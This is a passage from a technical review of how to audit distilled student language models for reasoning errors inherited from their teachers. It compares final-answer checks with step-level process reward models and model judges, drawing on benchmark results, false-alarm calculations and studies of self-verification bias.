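| Llama-3.1-8B, medical licensing | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
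| Mistral-7B, medical licensing | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

Mistral-7B started out so weak that the teacher's traces improved both its answers and its steps. On ARC-Challenge, the student already answered nearly every question correctly, and its explanations were short and closely tied to the answer, which left little room for false claims. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer is weak evidence of whether a long explanation is correct, and the student can imitate an expert's manner but lacks some of the expert's knowledge.

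### How much of the increase is copying

Copying the teacher's wrong steps can't explain most of the medical result. A student that imitated this teacher perfectly would have made errors in 17.3% of its steps, fewer than it made before training. Even if the distilled student repeated its teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher made them, those mistakes would account for only about a third of its wrong steps, or about 6% by the clinical expert's estimates.

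A second student, taught by the weaker Qwen3-14B, serves as a partial control. The judge found errors in 41.1% of its steps, compared with 50.3% for the student taught by DeepSeek, so about 9 points of the increase depend on having DeepSeek as the teacher. The other 10 or so points occurred with both teachers. They could come from a style the teachers share or from fine-tuning itself, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

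Jiang and colleagues tested one other explanation, that the student had learned to choose an answer first and then write a justification. They interrupted the reasoning traces at several points and measured the probability the student gave to its eventual answer. After distillation, this probability was 0.64 before any reasoning, down from 0.75, and the student settled on its answer later in the trace. If the student had learned to choose first, both changes should have gone the other way.

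After training, the student's 64-sample vote was correct on 159 questions it had previously missed. In 123 of them, the right option had already been the untrained student's second choice, so a small shift in probability was enough to change the winner without the student knowing more medicine.

In grade-school mathematics, copying may matter more. There the judge found errors in 8.8% of the teacher's steps and 6.7% of the untrained student's, so becoming more like the teacher would by itself have raised the student's error rate. That could explain about 2 of the 4.6 percentage points by which it rose.

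The medical teacher's traces had fewer errors than the student's, both before and after training, so an auditor can't judge the student by inspecting its training data.

### Correct traces with wrong answers

The final-answer check can also catch errors missing from the trace. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small students to answer questions from supplied text by writing two steps, one naming the type of question and one quoting the relevant fact. Simple rules produced the training traces, so a program could check every step the students later wrote.

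A student based on Llama-3.2-1B, trained only on correct traces, often wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer. The paper reports that this happened in 51.8% of samples on CoTemp, which has questions about events that overlap in time, 94.8% on Microsoft's MARCO search questions, and 5.5% on the simpler bAbI questions. But the student answered 34% of the MARCO questions correctly, so these are probably percentages of the correct traces, not of all samples. A checker that read only the trace would have passed all of these cases. A step-level check should therefore treat the sentence that states the answer as a step and test whether it follows from the others.

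Bhambri and colleagues also trained students on traces in which both steps were wrong but the final answer was right. The table shows how often each student gave the right answer and how often it named the type of question correctly.

| Student and test | Trained on correct traces: answer / step | Trained on wrong traces: answer / step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 52.9% / 47.1% | 63.9% / 20.4% |
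| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 39.6% / 39.1% | 45.6% / 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.0% / 60.0% | 79.3% / 21.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 94.4% / 60.6% | 95.2% / 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 26.3% / 60.4% | 20.3% / 6.9% |

In three of these five comparisons, an auditor who compared only answers would have preferred the student that had learned false steps. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the layout of the traces and ignored their meaning. The models are small and can often find the answers to these tasks without the intermediate steps, so the result may not hold for long derivations. Where it does, wrong answers don't reliably indicate which traces contain false steps.

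### The case for one verdict on the whole solution

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most serious evidence against step-level checking. It compares four checkers built on the same base models: an ORM and a PRM that output only scores, and an ORM and a PRM that write an analysis first. In mathematics, the score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, as in Lightman and colleagues' work. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the two were about equal. The PRM that wrote an analysis did poorly, and the ORM that wrote one was the most reliable overall.

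Lee and colleagues give three reasons. Step labels outside mathematics came from a language model and contained mistakes. The written PRM's training data kept only analyses that agreed with every step label, which removed many long traces. And a checker that judges every step has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, independently of the others, it flags a sound trace of T steps with probability

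1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

| False alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

To flag no more than 5% of sound 50-step traces, a checker can wrongly flag only about one sound step in a thousand. The medical judge's false alarm rate was probably far higher. It flagged 17.3% of the teacher's steps, while the clinical expert found errors in 2.4%. If the expert was right, the judge wrongly flagged at least 15% of the sound steps, and at that rate it would flag about two in three sound seven-step traces. Such a judge can still show that one student makes more errors than another, but it is poorly suited to deciding which traces to discard.

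False alarms also inflate recall. Suppose a 50-step trace contains one wrong step, and the checker has a 50% chance of catching it but also flags 1% of sound steps. It will flag the trace with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 69%, although it finds the error only 50% of the time. A step-level check could therefore seem to satisfy r > a while mostly flagging the wrong lines. The comparison is fair only if the auditor also counts false alarms and checks that the flags fall on the steps that contain errors.

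The formula overstates the problem when false alarms cluster, for example because a checker wrongly flags one kind of notation. Lee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays within a fixed bound. They derive the ORM bound by assuming that the variance of its error doesn't depend on length, so part of the contrast follows from that assumption. But in their measurements, too, both PRMs became worse relative to the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right as traces got longer.

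These results don't directly measure how well a PRM finds inherited errors, because Lee and colleagues count a checker as correct when its verdict matches the final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, a PRM that rejects it has made a mistake by this measure, but an auditor looking for inherited errors would want that rejection. Such solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, and both PRMs did particularly badly on them. The Qwen team appears to have used the same 521 solutions to test whether PRMs can find hidden errors, so Lee and colleagues' test would penalize a checker for rejecting solutions whose errors the Qwen team wanted it to find.

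Passing these solutions makes sense when the goal is to pick the best answer out of many, especially if the model corrected its mistake, but it hides the problem from someone auditing a student or choosing training data. The result also doesn't support comparing answers with a key, which would score perfectly on Lee and colleagues' measure without finding any hidden errors. Unlike an answer key, their ORMs use the reasoning, and the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other traces.

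Guo and colleagues asked a question closer to the auditor's. They had the same four models look for faulty solutions by giving either one verdict on the whole solution or a verdict on each step. They also tried giving the models a list of error types to look for, such as circular reasoning and guessing. The table gives the standard F1 scores.

| Judge | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, with list | Step by step, with list |
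|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Checking step by step helped in seven of the eight comparisons, and the exception involved the strongest judge. For three of the four judges, the list of error types helped more than dividing the solution into steps. The solutions averaged only about five steps, so false alarms had little chance to accumulate. For traces of that length, judging each step looks like the better choice. The evidence for very long traces is weaker and suggests caution about treating a single flag as proof of an error.

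### Judges that follow the answer

A model that reads the reasoning may still base its verdict on the answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) examined a benchmark score that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a model judge approves its reasoning. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 solutions with right answers, leaving the answer unchanged. Three judges approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the edited solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. In the comparison condition, this means h was no higher than the false alarm rate, so the judges added nothing to the answer check for these errors.

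When only the final answer was wrong, approval by the two larger judges fell sharply. It recovered somewhat when Taşaltı and colleagues inserted the same wrong number throughout the reasoning, which made the solution internally consistent.

The edits were less damaging than most real mistakes. A judge could reasonably ignore a changed number that no later step uses, since it looks like a typo, but a student that cancels digits uses the result in later steps. The judges also gave a single verdict on each solution, so the test is better evidence about that method than about checking each step separately.

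Yeadon and colleagues found a similar pattern with natural errors. When they told their judges the correct answer and warned them that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, recall rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On solutions with right answers but faulty steps, recall changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The answer key therefore raised w, which covers errors the final-answer check already catches, but had no measurable effect on h.

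When the judges received a wrong answer certified as correct, they flagged sound solutions 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge can therefore flag a specific step when it is reacting to the final answer.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to plant a reasoning error in a teacher, distil a student from that teacher and run both checks on the student. The comparison therefore rests on indirect evidence from three experiments, each of which provides part of the missing evidence.

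Li and colleagues planted errors in teachers, but not reasoning errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote mathematical traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, all ending in wrong answers. These traces replaced between 25% and 100% of the training data for a two-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy fell by at most 9 percentage points, even when every trace was flawed. The experiment measured only final answers, so it does not show how many false lemmas the student wrote after training.

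Bhambri and colleagues came closest to comparing the two checks, since they measured both answers and steps after training on wrong traces. But those traces came from rules instead of a teacher model, every trace was wrong, and the program that checked the steps had the correct steps to compare against. Their results show that a student's answers don't always reveal what it has learned, but not how many of the false steps a PRM or a model judge would have found.

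Digit-cancelling would suit the full experiment. A researcher could fine-tune a teacher to cancel digits in a fifth of its solutions, then distil one student from it and another from a clean copy. The researcher could choose sets of test fractions so that cancelling changes the answer in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases, which sets a directly. Running both checks on each set, with a limit on false alarms, would show how large a must be before comparing answers finds more errors than checking steps.

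## Why plausible but wrong steps pass a step-level check

A step-level check finds some kinds of student error more often than others. Published tests suggest five reasons why a checker accepts a wrong step. These reasons overlap, so several may apply to the same step.

### The plan is wrong but every line is true

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives an example from the GSM8K school problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question is how much she makes. A small Llama model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but there is no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. The right answer is $18.

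Hegde used a computer algebra program to test every equation in solutions written by LLaMA-2-7B, an old model that solved only 28% of the test questions. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, no equation was false, so checking the equations did not catch the error. Hegde also built a detector that checked whether a solution used the question's numbers and calculated the quantity it asked for. The detector flagged 12% of the solutions with a wrong plan and 18.3% of the correct solutions.

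A PRM or a model judge also receives the question, so it could detect that the multiplication makes no sense. However, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the question barely changed the scores of leading reward models, while altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them considerably. They conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and a solution to a misread question can be coherent.

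Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, provide more direct evidence about planning. They had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions, producing 2,995 faulty solutions, and sorted the steps into six kinds. Their score averages the F1 scores for wrong steps and right steps, and random guessing gets 50. The table shows simple averages of the published scores for each kind of step.

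| Kind of step | What it does | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits the problem into parts or makes a plan | 57 | 65 |
| Regathering | Collects the relevant facts and principles | 59 | 67 |
| Transformation | Restates the problem | 60 | 65 |
| Verification | Checks earlier steps | 66 | 75 |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from premises | 71 | 79 |
| Integration | Combines results into a conclusion | 79 | 81 |

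Both checkers did worst on the steps that interpret the question and plan the solution. The researchers suspect that PRM training data contains many deductions but too few planning steps.

### Changing one quantity to test the plan

Hegde proposes a test for wrong plans that needs no reference answer. A program first turns the written solution into a formula by replacing each number with the quantity it came from. Janet's solution becomes

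price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked).

The program then changes one quantity in the question, uses the formula to calculate the expected answer, and gives the model the changed question. If the price rises from $2 to $5, the formula gives 5 × 41 = 205. The model answered 450, so the solution failed the test.

A suitable change existed for 71% of the questions. Among those with a readable first solution, the test rejected 81.4% of solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question. It also rejected 45.5% of correct solutions, largely because the model got most of the changed questions wrong. Passing the test was stronger evidence than failing it. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were right, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested.

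The test can miss inherited errors. If a student always multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, it will answer 205 to the changed question, as the formula predicts, and the test will accept its solution. LLaMA-2's mistakes were rarely that regular, and only 16.4% of its wrong solutions passed. A habit learned from a teacher may be much more regular.

An auditor who can calculate the true answer to the changed question should compare the formula's prediction with that answer instead. The true answer at $5 an egg is $45, so the student's prediction of $205 would reveal the error. In a side experiment on 1,500 solutions, Hegde found that formulas from correct solutions predicted the true new answer 77.9% of the time, while formulas from wrong solutions did so only 7.2% of the time.

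All the wrong solutions in this study had wrong final answers, so a correct answer key would have caught them. Testing the plan is useful when no key exists, or when the teacher wrote the key and misread the question the same way the student did.

### Later steps fit an early mistake

Suppose 12 of the 24 seats on a bus are taken, and a 60-seat train is equally full. A student that cancels the twos in 12/24 gets 1/4 and concludes that 15 seats on the train are taken. A quarter of 60 is 15, so the second step follows from the first. If the checker accepts the first step, no later step contradicts it.

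In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that this pattern makes strong models' mistakes hard to detect. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, and had each model judge the solutions of all 15. The judges wrote out their reasoning and gave one verdict on each whole solution.

The judges accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from models that were better at solving problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' errors didn't simply come from harder problems. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are related, which may exaggerate this drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

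Zhou and colleagues read some of the solutions and found that strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, while weak models often contradicted themselves. A separate model judge also found fewer such surface errors in the solutions of stronger models.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem. GPT-4o was better than a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model at rejecting wrong solutions, but its advantage shrank when stronger models wrote the solutions. The judges gave a single verdict on each solution, and these results cover only solutions with wrong answers. Checking each step might work better.

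Step-level checkers have trouble finding where an error began. In Socratic-PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and o3-mini both tended to place errors later than they occurred. The auditor should therefore read the steps before a flagged step, since the habit the student learned may be in one of them.

### Training on pairs with a known first error

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, made training data for errors that later steps build on. They start with a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They change one step, confirm that it no longer follows from the steps before it, and have the prover recalculate everything after it as if the changed step were true. A language model then puts both chains into ordinary words, using the same names and background. The two texts are identical in substance up to the first error, and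 the faulty one stays coherent after it.

Training on 20,000 of these examples raised a Llama-3.1-8B checker's average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2. The examples contained logic puzzles and ProcessBench contains mathematics, so the improvement carried over to a different subject, but the checker still scored far below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached 73.5.

Chi and Wang also used their checkers to choose the best of eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with the Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with a Qwen model. The best existing checkers in the comparison scored only slightly lower, at 0.575 and 0.610. These comparisons don't measure how much of the gain comes from recalculating the later steps.

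The same data tests whether a model can find the first error. On 100 of the generated traces, Gemini-3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but identified the first wrong step in only 82.5% of cases. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. A model can therefore be accurate on individual steps but much worse at finding the source of an error.

### Most steps in the training data are correct

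In PRM800K, a large human-labelled dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because one bad step makes a solution faulty even if most of its other steps are sound. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that this surplus of correct steps trains checkers to give too much credit to plausible steps.

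If a checker can't tell whether a step is right, it minimises its training loss by giving the step a score equal to the overall share of correct steps, 0.731, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The score falls below 0.5 only if the step has features that are at least 0.731/0.269 = 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in right ones. A fluent sentence with one subtle mistake may have no such features, so it could pass.

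That tendency suits a student whose steps are right about 73% of the time. If only half of its steps are right, as in the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues, the threshold equivalent to 0.5 is 0.73. This correction assumes that the checker's scores are accurate probabilities on its training data and that only the proportion of right and wrong steps has changed, not what each kind looks like. An auditor should therefore confirm the new threshold on hand-labelled steps.

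*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests step-level checking on solutions from PRM800K into which GPT-4o inserted errors, with 83,456 labelled steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps, but also 69% of the wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues retrained this checker with a method called PRISM. Ordinary training asks for the correct label on each step separately. PRISM instead shows the checker a right step and a wrong step that could follow the same earlier steps, and minimises

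L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong steps, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. Each pair contains one step of each kind, so right steps no longer outnumber wrong ones.

PRISM also creates difficult wrong steps without new human labels by presenting a later step from the same solution as the next one. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root might appear before the calculation that leads to it, so the statement is true but comes too early. This method increased the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000. Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

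The table shows how each version did on PRMBench.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Ranking loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

More data helped little without the ranking loss. With the full method, the share of wrong steps that were accepted fell by 22 percentage points, but the false alarm rate tripled. If false alarms are independent across steps, the original checker would flag 35% of sound ten-step traces, and PRISM would flag 74%. Raising the original checker's threshold would also catch more errors, but Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM offered a better trade-off across a range of thresholds.

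A developer who has plenty of traces and is filtering them for training may accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed errors. Suppose a share p of the solutions are sound, and the checker accepts all of those and a share α of the faulty ones. The share of accepted solutions that are sound is then

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.5, this share is 59% when α is 0.69 and 68% when α is 0.47. Sampling more solutions doesn't change it. False alarms, by contrast, mostly reduce the amount of training data.

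PRISM may leave the checker's worst errors uncorrected. It discards pairs in which the checker scores the wrong step above the right one, because training on them was unreliable. If the checker scores "cancel the sixes" above "divide both numbers by 16", PRISM would discard the pair that could correct it.

### The error is something the student left out

To solve x² = 3x, a student divides both sides by x and gets x = 3. This step is valid only if x is not zero, so it misses the solution x = 0. The student's answer is still right if the question asks for the positive solution. To find the fault, the checker has to notice a condition that the student never stated.

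Song and colleagues tested missing conditions as one of nine categories in PRMBench. The two best models in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini, scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for people. The score combines how well a checker recognises right and wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

| Category | What the checker must handle | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
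|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 80.2 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Empirical soundness | Claims that contradict known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Step consistency | Steps that contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Domain consistency | Rules that don't apply to this problem | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
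| Confidence invariance | False claims in a confident tone | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | Missing conditions or premises | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Deception resistance | Statements with a subtle alteration | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Several correct solutions to one problem | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

An auditor can ignore the low scores for redundancy, because an unnecessary step is not wrong. Apart from redundant and circular reasoning, missing conditions were the hardest category for both models, while people found them about as easy as most other errors. The solutions in the last row contain no errors, so a checker that accepts everything would also do well on them, which makes the near-perfect scores there less impressive.

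Socratic-PRMBench shows a similar gap between conclusions that contradict known facts and deductions with a missing premise. As a judge, o3-mini scored 83.3 on the first and 73.9 on the second, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 74.7 and 66.6. Over all error types, o3-mini was the best judge at 75.7, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best process reward model at 68.0.

In step 2 of one example, a student model planned how to solve a differential equation but forgot to use a known point to determine the constant C. The process reward model (PRM) flagged only step 5, where the answer had become visibly wrong. If the student had guessed the right constant at the end, the PRM might have flagged nothing.

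In both tests, GPT-4o inserted the errors into correct solutions, and models may leave things out differently when they solve problems themselves. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead collected errors that models made on their own. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, and asked mathematicians to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A step counted as wrong if it was false, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

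Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, but it scored 37.3 here on the same task of finding the first error. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. The published scores for individual steps imply that the Qwen checker accepted about 90% of the right steps but flagged only 22% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 flagged at least 79% of the wrong steps, although it had written some of the solutions itself.

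Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers accepted nearly every step. The drop in performance from ProcessBench can't be attributed to omissions alone, because the harder problems, the stronger models that wrote the solutions and the stricter standard for a correct step may also have contributed. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably better checkers than GPT-5, but they also write solutions with subtler errors.

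### Separate labels for different errors

Training a checker on a single correctness score doesn't teach it what to look for. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker, PathFinder-PRM, trained to judge each step in two passes. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a wrong calculation, and whether the step is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps. It then uses those two predictions to judge the step as a whole.

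The training data contained about 400,000 solutions, most from PRM800K. PRM800K's human labels identify wrong steps but not the type of error, so a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 added the types. Pala and colleagues removed any of the model's labels that contradicted the original ones. If the model did not recognise an omission, its labels could still miss it, unless a human had already marked the step as wrong.

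PathFinder-PRM scored 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Pala and colleagues trained versions without some of its features, which shows where the gain came from.

| Checker | All categories | Missing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 57.6 |
| PathFinder-PRM | 67.7 | 61.7 |
| One error label instead of two | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| No separate passes for errors and overall verdict | 64.9 | 61.0 |

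Asking about errors before the overall verdict added 2.8 points, while splitting the errors into two types added only 0.4. On missing conditions, the two features added 0.7 and 1.4 points. Most of PathFinder's advantage over the Qwen checker in that category must therefore come from something else, perhaps the training data. PathFinder scored 69.5 on ProcessBench, below the Qwen checker.

Neither of PathFinder's error types refers specifically to missing conditions. A more direct prompt would ask the checker to list the conditions a step needs and then look for each one in the question and the earlier steps. These experiments don't test this, but Guo and colleagues' judges improved considerably when given a list of error types to look for, which suggests that naming the omission in the prompt may help.

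### Scores change with length and order

A step-level checker should give the same verdict when only the presentation of a solution changes. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,687 solutions, many with deliberately inserted errors. They added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered independent steps, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The table shows the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

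| Checker | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow-PRM looks stable, but its scores already had little relation to correctness, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.43 for the Qwen checker. Reviewers found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in about 11% of the reordered solutions they sampled, but damage should lower a score, not raise it. For Math-Shepherd, reordering moved the scores of faulty solutions closer to those of correct ones.

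Averaging the step scores is one way that extra steps can hide an error. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and m added steps have an average score of s, the overall average changes by

m(s − r) / (k + m).

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and the third is wrong. Their average is 0.70. Adding four harmless restatements that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, but the minimum stays at 0.1 as long as the added text doesn't change the other steps' scores. This is another reason to use the minimum in an audit.

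Shihab and colleagues tried three simple ways of detecting when extra steps or reordering had raised a score. Taking the lower of the PRM's score and a small model judge's score worked best, with an AUROC of 0.72 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Subtracting a penalty for the number of steps helped with restatements but could not help with reordering, which doesn't change that number.

A wrong step can also score higher because it is longer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, had a language model lengthen steps without changing their meaning or correctness, and PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores. Taking the minimum step score doesn't solve this problem, because the extra words raise the wrong step's own score.

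To correct the bias, they trained a second model to estimate how much of a score comes from wordiness, then subtracted that part and a fixed penalty for each token. They tested the correction by having the checker choose the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B. Average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 tokens to 258. With a length penalty alone, accuracy rose only to 58.2%. Like other best-of-N results, the accuracy gain doesn't show that the checker detected more wrong steps.

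This bias could distort a comparison of a student before and after distillation. If the student learns from its teacher to write longer steps and restate its results, a PRM may give it higher scores even if its reasoning hasn't improved. An auditor can test for this by rewriting a sample of steps the student wrote before distillation in the longer style and scoring both versions.

### Errors learned from a capable teacher

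Errors that a student model inherits from its teacher may be especially hard for a step-level checker to detect. No published study appears to have measured this, but there are several reasons to suspect it.

The usual filter on final answers removes many of the teacher's traces in which a bad plan or an early mistake led to a wrong answer. The errors that remain are more likely to be unstated conditions, shortcuts that happen to give the right answer, or false steps that nothing later contradicts. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a strong teacher's remaining mistakes will also include few obvious contradictions.

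The student also learns the teacher's style, which could help its errors pass if a checker gives extra credit to long, confident or familiar-looking steps. The version of Hegde's test that relies on the student's own answers would also miss a habit that the student applies consistently.

On the other hand, a small student may copy a strong teacher badly. It could contradict itself or make simple arithmetic mistakes that the teacher would not, and a checker would find those relatively easily. In the medical audit, the judge did find errors in the distilled student's reasoning, although nobody knows how many it missed.

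An auditor can measure the effect for a particular student by comparing the checker's recall on wrong steps the student wrote before and after distillation. Experts would label the wrong steps without knowing which version wrote them. Both sets should cover the same questions and kinds of error, and the checker's threshold should be set separately for each version to give the same false alarm rate. Lower recall after distillation would mean that the checker's flags understate how much the student's reasoning has worsened.

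## Choosing a checker that does not share the teacher's errors

The teacher is an obvious candidate to check its own student, because the developer already has access to it and it usually knows the subject better than the student does. But if the student learned to cancel digits from its teacher, the teacher may approve that step too. The teacher might still recognise the mistake if it is better at judging solutions than at producing them, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

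### When checking is easier than solving

Producing a solution involves searching through many possibilities, while judging one does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can also solve problems by testing one candidate after another, so the difference is the computation needed for the search. For example, multiplying six primes is far easier than finding them from their 32-digit product.

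The gap doesn't always exist. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), it can reverse when a question has many right answers, because a solver needs to find only one of them, while a checker must judge whichever answer it is given. Similarly, a teacher needs only one valid method to solve a problem, but may have to follow an unfamiliar one to check a student's trace. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that earlier work found no gap for Qwen2 models on factual questions, but argues that that finding does not hold for facts in general.

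In the fraction problem, a teacher that cancels digits can still test the answer 12/24 = 1/4 without using the bad rule, by multiplying 12 by 4, which gives 48, not 24. But to judge the step "the twos cancel", the teacher has to know whether digits cancel, and it is wrong about that.

One way to measure the gap is to see how much a checker improves a set of solutions by filtering them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define

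verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17 points. If the checker accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the gain is zero.

Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the steps of their own solutions in Hard2Verify, their olympiad test. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The solving rate is a low bar, because a checker that accepts every step judges all the right ones correctly and so matches that rate without finding any errors.

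### Judging one's own mistakes

The gap is useful to an auditor only if it persists when the checker judges its own errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from six small open models and had each model judge all of them, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Each judge worked in a fresh context and did not know which model had written the answer.

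Some judges are more lenient than others and some models' mistakes are more convincing, so comparing raw acceptance rates would be misleading. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that accounted for both, with an extra term for cases where a model judged its own answer. The odds ratio for that term ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. Because these ratios compare odds rather than probabilities, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at 2.32 and about 90% at 8.53.

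Models may accept their own errors partly because they generally favor answers in their own style. Jin and colleagues ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and found that models' preference for their own answers was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The effect was 26 points for Gemma, close to zero for two models and negative for another. So there is strong evidence that models accept their own errors, but weaker evidence that this goes beyond ordinary self-preference.

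When the models worked through the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they still repeated it or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model answer afresh, turned any disagreement between its two answers into a specific question about the image, and asked the model that question without showing it either answer. This method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative they tried.

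An auditor could do the same with reasoning steps by asking "Is 6 a factor of 16?" instead of "Is this step right?" A model that habitually cancels digits may still answer the first question correctly. This is an extrapolation, because the study covered final answers about images and did not involve student or teacher models.

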